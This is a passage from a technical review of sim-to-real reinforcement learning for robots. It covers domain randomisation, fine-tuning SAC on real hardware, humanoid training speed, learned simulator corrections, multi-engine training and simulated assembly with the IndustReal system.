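The most likely explanation is that 128 random draws leave large parts of the randomised range empty. Suppose that six properties matter, such as friction and payload mass, and divide the range of each into three equal parts. The real robot's friction lies in one of the three parts, its payload in one of three, and so on. A simulated copy resembles the real robot if it falls in the same part for all six properties, which happens with probability $(1/3)^6$, or 1 in 729. With $N$ copies and $k$ properties, the chance that at least one copy resembles the real robot is

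$$P=1-\left(1-3^{-k}\right)^{N}$$

For six properties, this is about 16% with 128 copies and more than 99.99% with 8,192, which would contain about 11 such copies on average. The number of properties matters a great deal:

| Properties that matter | Chance of a match, 128 copies | Chance of a match, 8,192 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 16% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 34% |

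The calculation is only an illustration. A policy can often cope with a robot that lies between the ones it trained on, and so may not need a close match. Adding copies doesn't help if the real robot lies outside the ranges used in training, as OpenAI's soft fingertips did.

It does fit the simulated scores, however. A policy can do well on 128 particular robots without learning to handle the whole range. This is consistent with Muratore and colleagues' result from the first section, that adding simulators never increases the optimistic bias of the training score.

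### One draw per copy, or a new draw at each reset

The calculation assumes that each copy keeps the same properties throughout training. If the program draws new properties whenever a robot restarts, the number of copies matters much less. A run of 250 million steps, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps, contains at least 250,000 episodes and therefore at least 250,000 draws, whether it uses 128 or 8,192 copies. In the six-property example, about 340 of those draws would resemble the real robot.

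Redrawing does not entirely remove the effect. PPO is on-policy, so with 128 copies most updates would contain no robot like the real one, and the policy could forget what it had learned from earlier draws. SAC's replay buffer reduces this problem by mixing old and new draws.

Keeping each simulated copy's conditions fixed and redrawing them every episode are both common practices. *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains pairs of small wheeled vehicles in Isaac Gym, assigns each copy one obstacle layout at the start and keeps it across resets. It adds copies to get more variety, because redrawing the layout every episode takes computing time and can destabilise training.

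*PDM* (2026) trains a humanoid with 8,192 simulated copies in Isaac Lab and sets some randomised properties only once, at startup. It splits the copies between two versions of the task and reassigns them at random at each reset, so that both versions cover the full range of each property. *MorFiC* (2026) randomises every 10 seconds, in episodes of about 20 seconds, so its 4,096 copies do not set a fixed limit on the variety of simulated conditions.

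Apart from adding variety in the physics, more copies can also help a policy learn the task in simulation. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different numbers of copies on a simulated manipulation task with several stages. Small numbers were enough to make progress when the robot started close to the goal, but large numbers were essential when it had to complete the whole task. Those are success rates in simulation, so they concern the effect of incomplete training. In the Go1 experiment, both policies had learned the simulated task, and the difference appeared only on hardware.

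### The choice of what to vary

Thousands of copies add useful variety only if they differ in properties that matter on the real robot. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of copies at 8,192 and changed which properties varied between them. They used the Unitree Go2, a successor to the Go1. Each policy in their first experiment trained for 250 million steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

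The team trained two policies with random masses, lengths and centres of mass. One also trained with a random friction coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, while the other's was fixed at 1.0. The team then ran each policy ten times on a wet vinyl sheet. The robot fell in three trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. This is weak evidence that randomizing friction helps, because if it made no difference, three falls among the 20 trials would all occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. On carpet, the two policies were hard to tell apart.

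The results were clearer when the team had the robot walk across the side of a slope in an indoor facility that imitates the moon's surface. A policy trained on flat ground without any randomisation fell in nine of ten trials. The policy with random friction, which had also never seen a slope, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. A third policy, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed the slope or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned in simulation that stopping avoids the penalty for falling.

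On the flat surface in the same facility, all three policies did about equally well, including the one without randomisation. Training with 8,192 identical copies was therefore enough for flat ground but nearly useless for the incline. The slope policy's training was more relevant to the incline and also longer, at 350 million steps.

### Performance that more simulation did not recover

As and colleagues also studied what remains after large-scale simulation. They trained policies for three robots, which together went through more than 100 training runs in the real world:

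| Robot and task | What happened when the simulation-trained policy ran on hardware |
|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda arm: find, grasp and lift a cube, using small greyscale camera images | Found and approached the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it |
| Unitree Go1: follow joystick commands | Was unstable at times, after deliberately restricted training |
| Remote-controlled race car: park at a target as fast as possible | Often overshot the target |

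All three policies solved their simulated tasks but did worse on hardware. For the arm, the team blames unmodelled contact between gripper and cube and differences between rendered and real images. For the car, it blames tyre friction and drifting, which are hard to model.

The Go1's loss is weaker evidence that simulation alone leaves a gap than the results from the arm and the car. In this part of the work, the team limited forward speed commands in simulation to 0.5 metres per second in either direction, instead of the usual 1.5, so that there would be something left to learn on the robot. The 8,192-copy policy that transferred well had trained with the full range.

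The choice of algorithm does not explain the losses. The team also trained PPO policies with networks of the same size, and they matched SAC's scores in simulation. On all three robots, both scored well below what SAC later achieved by learning on the hardware. Training in simulation was close to complete, and most of the remaining loss came from inaccuracies in the simulator.

### The downward spiral

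The policy can keep learning on the real robot to remedy this, but simply restarting SAC there can make it worse and cause it to lose what it learned in simulation. As and colleagues trace this to the critic.

1. In simulation, the critic learned the return of each action under the simulator's physics. On the real robot, some of these estimates are wrong.
2. Where the critic rates an action too highly, the actor learns to choose it more often.
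3. These choices take the robot into states that it rarely visited in simulation, where the critic is even less accurate.
4. The new data move the correct estimates again, and the cycle repeats.

When the physics of the simulated race car changed slightly after training, the critic in ordinary SAC began to overestimate returns across many states as the driving got worse. With the modified procedure, most of the critic's errors stayed near zero.

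Their analysis compares how quickly the critic recovers with how quickly the actor changes. Let $e$ be the distance between the critic's current parameters and those that would best fit the current policy and data. Suppose that each critic update leaves at most a fraction $q<1$ of that error. If the critic gets $M$ updates before the actor gets one, the actor's new parameters $\theta$ differ from $\theta^{\text{eq}}$, the result with a fully adjusted critic, by at most

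$$\|\theta-\theta^{\text{eq}}\|\;\le\;\beta_\pi\,\|C\|\,q^{M}\,\|e\|$$

Here $\beta_\pi$ is the actor's learning rate, and $C$ measures how strongly an error in the critic affects the actor. If each critic update leaves 90% of the error, only 12% remains after 20 updates. Engineers can therefore protect the policy by updating the actor less often or making its updates smaller. The bound is an approximation that holds near the correct critic, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

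### Learning on the real robot

The procedure that worked uses standard SAC with several precautions. Besides restoring the internal state of the optimiser when training resumes, the team tested three of them separately:

| Precaution | What the team did | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the simulated data | Drew half of each training batch from the simulator at first, and none after five episodes | Learning was slower and less stable |
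| Collect real data before learning | Ran the unchanged policy for 5,000 steps on the arm and the Go1, and 1,250 on the car | The Go1 and the car lost performance; the arm learned anyway |
| Update the actor slowly | Updated it once per 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate | No robot improved, even with the real data collected first |

The second precaution replaces the first when the simulated data are no longer available. Data from earlier experiments on the same robot also helped. The team ran four trials in sequence, each with access to the real data from earlier trials, and performance rose on all three robots as the data accumulated.

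After about ten minutes of training, including time for resetting the robot and sending data over the internet, the arm grasped the cube almost every time. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials, and the Go1 became more stable. A person still had to reset each robot after every episode and monitor its safety.

The Go1's 5,000 initial real steps correspond to 100 seconds of walking at 50 decisions per second. For the same task in simulation, Zakka and colleagues measured about 417,000 steps per second with PPO on one data-centre GPU, which would produce 5,000 steps in about a hundredth of a second. The real steps were valuable because they came from the right physics, which faster simulation can't supply.

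### Faster, cruder simulation for navigation

In a different kind of task, making the simulator less accurate gave better results on the robot. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained policies that guide a four-legged robot through an unfamiliar building to a target up to 30 metres away. The robot has a depth camera and receives the target's position relative to itself, but has no map. Once per second, the policy sets the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A separate controller moves the legs.

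The team compared two ways of simulating the robot's movement. Kinematic simulation ignores the legs and moves the robot straight to where it would be after one second at the chosen speed, or leaves it in place if it would hit something. Dynamic simulation computes the torques in the legs and the legs' contact with the ground 240 times per second.

They trained kinematic and dynamic policies for three robots in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, with three random seeds for each combination. Each policy trained on eight GPUs for three days. In simulated tests in 110 buildings not used in training, the kinematic policies did better overall, and often beat the dynamic ones even when the test used dynamic simulation.

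The real-world tests used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in a 325-square-metre office lobby. The robot ran the same five routes with each of the three seeds, for 15 runs per row. Near-collisions are the average number of times per run that the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
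|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | 20% | 67% | 77 | 13 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |

The iGibson policy did much better on the real robot than in simulation, so a simulated score can be too low as well as too high.

Truong and colleagues offer two explanations for the kinematic policies' success. The first is that these policies get more experience. In a separate comparison with longer training, the kinematic policy completed about 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic policy completed about 50 million in seven and still scored 12 points lower in dynamic simulation. The second is that dynamic policies learn the quirks of one simulated body. For a smaller robot, the A1, a policy trained with Habitat's dynamics succeeded in 50% of runs simulated with those dynamics but only 22% with iGibson's, although both simulators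 use versions of the same physics engine.

The experiment does not separate these explanations, because the cruder simulator was also faster. The sample was also small, with fifteen runs in one lobby.

The result depends on Spot's own controller, which Boston Dynamics had already developed on the real robot. Because that controller follows speed commands well, calculating where the robot will be a second later is a good model of the policy's part of the problem. The detailed simulation modelled the legs with a different controller from Spot's, so some of its extra detail was wrong. Truong and colleagues say their approach would not work for learning to walk or to manipulate objects with fingers, where the policy has to handle contact itself.

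The team improved the crude simulator further with some real data. They sent Spot 6,000 random speed commands, measured the errors in its response, and added similar errors during training. The robot had already succeeded on every run, but its average score for path efficiency rose from 83% to between 88% and 89%, where 100% means it always took the shortest path.

### Better motion models without the legs

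Later work has kept the fast simulators but replaced the simple motion rule with a model of the real robot. For *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* (2024), Bono, Poirier and colleagues measured how a real robot and its controller respond to speed commands and built that behaviour into Habitat. They report large gains in real-world navigation performance and robustness over earlier work. A follow-up, *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), reports that when the simulated robot jumps from one position to the next during training, the real robot stops between steps and so moves very slowly. It also depends heavily on the quality of its controller.

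Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, applied the same idea in a GPU simulator. They recorded how a Unitree Go2 responded to commands and fitted two models. A small neural network predicts how far the robot moves and turns in each tenth of a second, given its recent commands. A linear formula predicts the speed that the robot's sensors will report, which can differ from its actual speed. The training data for the Go2 covered about 44 minutes of movement. Once both models were fitted, training a policy took about five minutes.

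They compared this policy with a baseline trained in the same simulator with the simulator's original motion model. Over ten runs in each of two rooms with obstacles, the new policy reached the target without a collision in all 20 runs, and the baseline did so in 4. Both policies were trained in a fast parallel simulator, so speed does not explain the difference. The new policy also received its last few speed readings as input, unlike the baseline, so the motion models may not account for all of the improvement.

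In tests with a wheeled robot in a separate physics simulator, success fell from 92% to 47% when the team calculated the reported speed from the predicted movement instead of using the sensor model. A policy can fail when its speed signal differs slightly from the one it trained with, even if the simulated movement is accurate.

In their two-vehicle work, Liu and colleagues reduce the mismatch by making the real robot behave like the simulated one. The policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as moving ahead 20 centimetres, and a controller on each vehicle corrects the movement until the action is complete. On the real vehicles, that action produced 19.4 centimetres of movement, compared with 13.4 under a policy trained by ordinary domain randomisation.

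They also derive a limit on the performance gap. If the same action from the same state leads to next states that differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average between simulation and reality, then

$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}|\le\frac{\gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected return and $L_V$ is the most that the return can change per unit of change in the state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, because a small error in each step affects everything that follows. In ten real runs on each of four tasks, the vehicles never collided, although up to 20% of the runs on a task ran out of time. Waiting for both vehicles to be ready before each action also made the tasks take longer.

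### Training in a simulator and testing a learning algorithm in one

In the Go1 experiments, the policy trains first on thousands of simulated robots and then on a single real one. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that researchers often confuse two similar uses of a simulator.

Some researchers want to solve the simulator, meaning they want the best policy for the simulated system. They can run thousands of copies, restart from any state, and keep only the best policy found. Others use the simulator as a proxy for how well an algorithm would learn in the real world, where it has one environment, can't undo a mistake, and every failure has consequences. Their simulated test should use one copy, and its score should count the rewards earned during learning.

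Testing an algorithm with many parallel copies can make it look better suited to learning on a single real machine than it is. Vandergrift and colleagues tested PQN, an algorithm built for many parallel copies, on a small version of the Atari game Asterix. With one copy instead of 128, it learned much more slowly. Keeping the same number of updates also lowered its final performance, and the team had to collect longer stretches of data between updates to correct this.

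They treat the transfer of a trained policy to a real robot as a separate case, in which the simulator's role is clear. But both uses of a simulator appear in that case. Training the Go1 with 8,192 copies is solving a simulator, where parallel copies are an advantage. The simulator was a proxy for a real robot when As and colleagues changed the friction or replaced the arm's cube with a soft ball to see whether learning stayed stable.

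Vandergrift and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to use whatever gives the fastest results and deal with real-world limits later, provided that researchers state which of their results depend on the simulator. They also note that some real systems resemble parallel copies, such as a recommendation service with many users at once. In their scheme, though, all those users together form a single environment, so a simulated test would still need only one copy.

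## Humanoid robots: retraining in minutes and correcting the simulator

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) argues for fast training on the basis of the loop described in the first section. Developers train a policy, test it on the robot, correct the simulator and train again until the policy is reliable, so faster training shortens every round.

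The strongest argument that speed can narrow the simulation-to-reality gap is that fast training lets a team correct the simulator more often, and those corrections narrow the gap. The argument does not require faster simulators to be more accurate. Humanoid robots are a good test of it because they have many joints, and their training runs had grown back to several hours even on GPU simulators.

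### How many more rounds faster training buys

The number of rounds that fit into $H$ working hours is

$$N=\frac{H}{t_{\text{train}}+t_{\text{test}}+t_{\text{fix}}}$$

where the three times are for training, testing on the robot, and finding and correcting the fault. Suppose that testing and correcting take two hours together. If training takes three hours, a 40-hour week holds 8 rounds. If training takes 20 minutes, it holds 17. Training became nine times faster, but the team gets only about twice as many rounds. A team with several GPUs can also train ten versions of a policy overnight, so fast training matters most when each version depends on what the last test showed.

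Seo and colleagues also note that wider randomisation, rough ground and penalties for violent movement help transfer but lengthen each round, and that a faster learning method can recover that time.

### Walking in fifteen minutes

Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The policies had to follow commands for speed and turning rate on flat and rough ground. The simulator pushed the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, delayed its commands, and varied its mass, friction, and the stiffness and damping of its joint controllers. For the G1 it also varied the centre of mass. One command in five was to stand still, so the robot would learn not to march on the spot.

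The team used two off-policy methods, FastSAC and FastTD3. FastSAC is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), the method from the previous section, tuned for thousands of parallel environments. Both methods learned to follow the commands within 15 minutes, much faster than PPO. In a harder version of the task, with a push every 1 to 3 seconds, PPO struggled while the off-policy methods still learned quickly.

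The team also simplified the reward. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, each with a weight to tune. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, and nearly the same ones for both robots. This shortens the loop too, because there are fewer weights to tune between rounds.

### Why reusing data helps humanoids more than four-legged robots

PPO discards its data after each update, which matters little when simulation is fast, as it was for ANYmal. Rough ground slows the simulator, and Seo and colleagues found that simulation often became the bottleneck there, which favours a method that reuses old simulation data. More network updates per simulated step usually made training faster.

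Old data also cover more situations. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) spent a million steps training a simulated hand to turn a cube, then collected another million steps with the finished policy. The stored training data covered a much wider range of finger movements and cube positions than the new data, which clustered around what the final policy already did. A method that learns only from the latest policy's data needs far more simulation to cover the same range. This hardly matters for robots with few joints. FlashSAC did only slightly better than PPO on four-legged robots and simple grippers, but on humanoids and robot hands it learned much faster and finished with higher scores.

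The difficulty with old data lies in the critic, which learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can feed on themselves. SAC usually trains two critics and takes the lower estimate as a precaution against overestimates. Seo and colleagues got better results from the average of the two:

$$y=r+\gamma\left(\tfrac12\big[Q_1(s',a')+Q_2(s',a')\big]-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right)$$

Here $y$ is the value both critics learn to predict, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is an action the policy would take there. The last term favours policies with varied actions, which keeps the robot exploring. The team also normalised the signals inside the networks and limited each action to the range its joint can reach.

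Kim and colleagues also trained quickly, but with nearly the opposite approach. They updated the networks only twice per 1,024 new steps, but made them about ten times larger than FastSAC's and constrained them so that the critic's errors could not grow. Both methods beat PPO on humanoids, so the advantage probably comes from reusing data and not from one particular setting. FastSAC may give up some quality for speed. In simulated tests in *FastDSAC* (2026), its returns rose very quickly, then became less stable and finished lower than those of the method the paper proposes. A team can accept that in a 15-minute trial run but may want a steadier method for its final policy.

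### What the real humanoids showed

Seo and colleagues ran their policies on both robots with no further training. They also trained the G1 to copy recorded human movements, and the real robot lifted a box, pushed an object and completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. Training these policies took four data-centre GPUs and 16,384 parallel environments, so the 15-minute figure applies only to walking.

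The team's hardware evidence consists of demonstrations. It gives no number of trials, fall rate or tracking error for the real robots, and it ran its comparison with PPO in simulation. The demonstrations show that 15 minutes of training can produce a policy that works on a humanoid, but not whether the performance gap is smaller than after a slower run. The team also did not count its rounds of correction, so its argument about the loop is plausible but unmeasured.

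Later work on fast off-policy training offers similar evidence. *FastDSAC* (2026), a different paper from the *FastDSAC* above, shows time-lapse pictures of a G1 walking backwards and carrying a load. *QF3* (2026), which builds on the FastTD3 recipe, reports a humanoid policy that transferred without further training.

Kim and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a 29-joint G1 with FlashSAC and with PPO, using the same rewards and the same measures for transfer, and then tested both on the robot:

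| Task on the real G1 | Training time with FlashSAC | Training time with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable walking on flat ground | About 20 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Climbing stairs 15 centimetres high | About 4 hours | Nearly 20 hours |

The two methods reached about the same ability on the robot, as one would expect when both learn from the same simulator, but one trained faster. The time saving comes from the learning algorithm, since the physics ran no faster. Kim and colleagues describe the robot's walking as stable but give no success rates, so they could have missed a small difference between the final policies.

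### Learning what the simulator gets wrong

More rounds help only if the team can find and correct the fault. Bao and colleagues say the most effective first step is often to correct the masses and centres of mass of the robot's parts. Motors are harder to correct. The current in a motor's coils takes time to build up, so torque lags behind the command and peaks lower than it would in an ideal motor. Policies trained without this lag tend to be too aggressive or badly timed.

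Hwangbo and colleagues used a learned correction for ANYmal's motors. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues applied the idea to a whole drone, Swift, which flew a 75-metre lap through seven gates using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. The team first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator, then flew it on the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position.

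The recordings revealed two kinds of error, which the team modelled separately. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were partly random, so the team used Gaussian processes, which predict a range of possible values. Errors in the simulated forces were mostly repeatable, so a simpler method that looks up the most similar recorded moments was enough. The team added both models to the simulator and continued training there.

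Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Kaufmann and colleagues call the error models instrumental in the transfer. But the data came from the same track as the races, and the drone can fail if the lighting or surroundings change.

### ASAP: correcting the actions of a humanoid

In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He, Jiawei Gao and colleagues used real data in a similar way to teach a Unitree G1 athletic movements. Their method has five steps:

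1. They adapt recorded human movements to the robot's body and train a policy in Isaac Gym to copy them.
2. They run this policy on the real robot and record its movements and commands.
3. They set the simulator to a recorded state and apply the recorded action plus a correction from a small network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network until the simulated robot's next state matches the recorded one.
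4. They freeze the correction network, build it into the simulator and continue training the policy there.
5. They run the retrained policy on the real robot without the correction network.

In the corrected simulator, the next state is

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\pi^{\Delta}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator and $\pi^{\Delta}$ is the correction network. The fifth step can look odd at first. Suppose that a real ankle bends 9 degrees when the policy commands 10, while the simulated ankle bends the full 10. The correction subtracts one degree from the simulated command, and the policy learns to ask for about 11. The real ankle already falls short, so on the robot the policy's command needs no adjustment.

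After correction, the average error in the position of the real G1's body parts fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres (18%) for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres (30%) for the "Silencer", a basketball celebration. The real-robot tests compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one.

The team compared the method with other remedies in simulation, training in Isaac Gym and testing in Isaac Sim or Genesis as stand-ins for the real world. The method gave lower tracking errors in these tests than system identification, domain randomisation or a learned model that adjusts the predicted state instead of the action. Nobody knows whether careful system identification would have done as well on the robot.

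The improvement on hardware came from correcting the simulator with real data. The policy trained in the same fast simulator before and after, and the correction was the main change. The policy had also trained for longer by then, and the team did not test the extra training without the correction. But that training would have used the same inaccurate model of the ankles.

Fast retraining did not remove the main obstacle, which was collecting data from real robots. Two robots were damaged during the work, and the 100 clips the team recorded were enough to correct the simulator only for the ankle joints.

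### How far a correction carries over

A correction is most useful if the team can fit it once and use it to train many policies. Several later papers suggest that ASAP's correction may not allow this. According to *TAM* (2026), such corrections usually depend on one policy's actions, one task or one round of data collection, so a new policy may need new recordings. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) describes a version that trains a separate correction for each group of similar movements, because one model for all of them transferred less well. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) refits ASAP's model on its own hardware and criticises the model's dependence on data from the particular robot.

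A correction to the action would also miss fast effects such as friction and torque limits, because the policy acts far less often than the simulator computes the physics. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) therefore also considers a correction to the motor torques, computed 1,000 times a second, which can represent these effects.

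In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted one correction for the G1 and reused it for running, pushing and jumping. The data was 6.5 minutes of ordinary walking, recorded with the robot's own sensors and no motion capture. For each joint, a small network receives the last three position errors and speeds, covering 60 milliseconds, and adjusts the joint's target. Joints with the same type of motor share a network, so each network has more data to train on.

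Walking data, unlike data from a robot hanging in the air, can be compared with simulation only if the simulated step starts with the same forces under the feet as the recorded one. Simulated ground is slightly soft, and a foot has to sink into it to carry weight. Raising the simulated body by 2 millimetres cuts the force on the foot by about half. If the replay starts with the wrong forces, the network learns to compensate for the bad start instead of the motors' errors. Fey and colleagues trained a separate estimator that uses the joint and motion sensors to predict how deep and at what angle each simulated foot should sit.

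They then compared policies from the corrected simulator with policies from the original one. Only the second group trained with randomised robot properties.

| Test on the real G1 | Original simulator, randomised | Corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Running at commands of 1 to 2.5 metres per second | Followed the command | Followed it about as well, with 20% less torque |
| Running at a command of 3 metres per second | Motors overheated after a few seconds | Ran at 3.13 metres per second |
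| Pulling down on a force gauge | Baseline error | 43% lower error |
| Jump that copies a recorded movement | Worked | Worked, and jumped higher |
| Jump after further training for height | Failed on landing | Landed stably, even when pushed |

The last two rows show that extra training in an inaccurate simulator can make a policy worse. The uncorrected policy could jump, but after the team trained it further to jump higher, it failed on landing. Fey and colleagues think it had learned to exploit the inaccurate motor model.

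The gains came from the 6.5 minutes of real data, not from randomisation, since the policies with more of it did worse. The samples are small, with five running trials per speed and four trials per commanded force. The correction ignores motor temperature and how one joint's motor affects another, so a robot that has been running for an hour may behave differently from the one used to collect the data.

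### Training in several physics engines at once

Training can be varied by using different simulators as well as by randomising parameters. *PolySim* describes a system that trains one humanoid policy in several simulators at the same time. Each simulator runs as a separate program, and a common interface converts units, joint limits and observations so that the learner receives the same kind of data from each. Trajectories pass directly between GPUs.

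The team trained policies on 14 movements from the ASAP dataset without the usual random variation of masses and friction, then tested them both in the simulators used for training and in others. An attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives success rates, with results from simulators not used for training in italics.

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
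|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | *4%* | *72%* | *12%* |
| Isaac Gym | 100% | *32%* | *50%* |
| Isaac Sim | *14%* | 96% | *4%* |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | *40%* | 100% | *10%* |
| All three | 93% | 100% | *56%* |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo over training in Isaac Sim alone, which was the weakest starting point. The gain over Isaac Gym alone was 6.4 points. Adding a second simulator did not always help. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together gave slightly worse results in MuJoCo than training in Genesis alone.

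When the team trained a policy in one simulator after another, the policy lost much of what it had learned in the earlier ones. A policy trained in three simulators in sequence did worse in Isaac Gym than one trained in two.

Using three simulators adds variety but slows training. One iteration took 2.1 seconds in Isaac Gym alone and 5.0 seconds with all three, because each iteration waits for the slowest simulator. The hardest movements needed 20,000 iterations, which is about 12 hours at the first rate and 28 at the second. Faster simulators would reduce the extra time.

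The team also offers a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap than any single one. It starts from the same kind of bound as the two-vehicle work in the previous section, in which the gap grows with the largest distance between the simulated and the real next state. The proof assumes that some mixture comes closer to reality than any single simulator does, and this is a demanding assumption. A physics engine usually gives one definite next state. If simulator $i$ misses the real next state by $d_i(s,a)$ and the mixture uses it with weight $w_i$, the mixture's distance from reality is

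$$d_{\text{mix}}(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s,a)\;\ge\;\min_i d_i(s,a)$$

In any one situation, then, the mixture is no more accurate than the best simulator, but it can reduce the worst error across situations. Suppose one engine is exact while the robot is in the air but off by 3 centimetres at each landing, and another is exact at landing but off by 3 centimetres in the air. An equal mixture is off by 1.5 centimetres in both cases, which halves the worst error. Mixing engines cannot correct for an effect that they all leave out.

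A better reason to expect transfer is that a policy trained to work in three engines can't depend on the quirks of one, which is also the reasoning behind domain randomisation. The hardware evidence is thin. The team reports that all the policies it tried on a real G1 worked without further training, but gives no error measurements and no comparison with a policy from a single simulator. It also used ordinary domain randomisation in training, so how much the extra engines contributed is unknown.

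### Testing in a second simulator

A sim-to-sim test runs a policy in a simulator it did not train in. When researchers retrain policies quickly and repeatedly, the test can screen out the worst ones before anyone tries them on the robot.

A sim-to-sim test is also useful when the second simulator has known faults. Fey and colleagues built target simulators with deliberately altered friction, damping and delay, so that they could check each part of their method against a known answer. With the hardest target, policies stayed upright for 20 seconds in 97% of trials when the replay began with the correct foot forces, and in 50% when it did not. They could not directly measure those forces on the real robot.

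The test is much weaker as a forecast of real performance. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use the PhysX engine, yet a policy trained in one succeeded in only 14% or 32% of attempts in the other. Simulators can differ greatly because of their settings, so a failure in the second may be little evidence of how the policy would perform on the robot. A policy will also pass if it exploits a fault that both simulators share, such as rigid feet or ideal motors.

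Some groups are trying to make such tests more informative. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) presents RoboGauge, a MuJoCo test suite that runs policies for four-legged robots at several difficulty levels under randomised conditions and combines the results into one robustness score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, argues that developers have to check every such stand-in test against results on the physical robot, and again whenever the policies or the conditions change.

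## Robot arms: grasping and assembly

Arms that grasp and assemble objects have gained less from simulation than walking robots, although policies for both train in the same GPU simulators. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, quotes an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot: "the floor doesn't do anything." A floor stays the same whatever the robot does, so it is easy to simulate. But a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can produce a grip that fails on a real hammer.

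### Small errors, crude contact and cameras

Assembly tolerances are far smaller than those of walking. Suppose an arm must slide a gear onto a shaft, and the gear's hole is 0.5 millimetres wider than the shaft. A perfectly centred gear has 0.25 millimetres to spare on each side. If the gear sits 15 centimetres below the wrist, a wrist error of one degree moves it by 2.6 millimetres, about ten times the margin. A walking robot can usually place its foot that far off target and keep walking. Factory clearances can be even smaller. Zhang, Tomizuka and Li (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion*, put the clearance in many industrial insertions below 0.1 millimetres, and below zero when a soft socket has to stretch around the part.

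An ordinary camera can rarely locate a part to within a quarter of a millimetre, so the arm has to press the part against the surface and slide it until it drops in. Success therefore depends on contact forces, which simulators compute badly. *TDC* (2026), a paper on force control, calls the mismatch between simulated and real forces the central challenge in transferring such skills. Simulating contact accurately also takes a lot of computation. According to *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), one pair of intricate parts can require 1,000 to 10,000 contact points, with a difficult equation to solve at each.

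Cameras add a visual gap that the walking policies in the earlier sections mostly avoided, because they relied on joint sensors and height measurements. *simDP*, a study of camera-based transfer, cites several papers that treat differences in appearance as a main cause of failure in policies that use colour images. Depth and touch sensors are less affected, but they can lose detail a robot needs to tell similar objects apart.

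These errors accumulate. The Franka arm that As and colleagues trained solved its task in simulation, but on hardware it often found the cube and then failed to lift it.

### IndustReal: assembly policies from Isaac Gym

Tang and colleagues, from NVIDIA and four universities, set out to transfer a whole assembly sequence from simulation to a real arm. A Franka Panda arm with a camera on its wrist had to find a part on a table, pick it up, carry it to its socket and insert it. The parts were six metal pegs between 8 and 16 millimetres across, three gears, and two American mains plugs. The pegs and gears had clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. The team used no force sensor, specialised gripper, human demonstrations or training on the real robot.

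The researchers trained the policies in Isaac Gym with PPO, using Factory, an extension that simulates contact between detailed shapes without simplifying them. Standard methods were enough to train the picking and carrying policies, but the insertion policy succeeded only about 12% of the time until the researchers added three techniques.

One of them deals with simulator exploitation. Fast physics engines let solid objects overlap slightly, and a policy can learn to push a peg through the wall of its hole. After each simulated episode, the program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds the greatest depth $d$ to which any of them entered the socket. If $d$ exceeds 1 millimetre, the episode does not count towards the policy update. Otherwise the program multiplies the episode's return by

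$$w=1-\tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how strict the discount is. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 millimetre, for example, an episode with no overlap keeps its full return, and one with half a millimetre of overlap keeps 54% of it. The policy thus learns mostly from episodes in which the simulated contact was believable.

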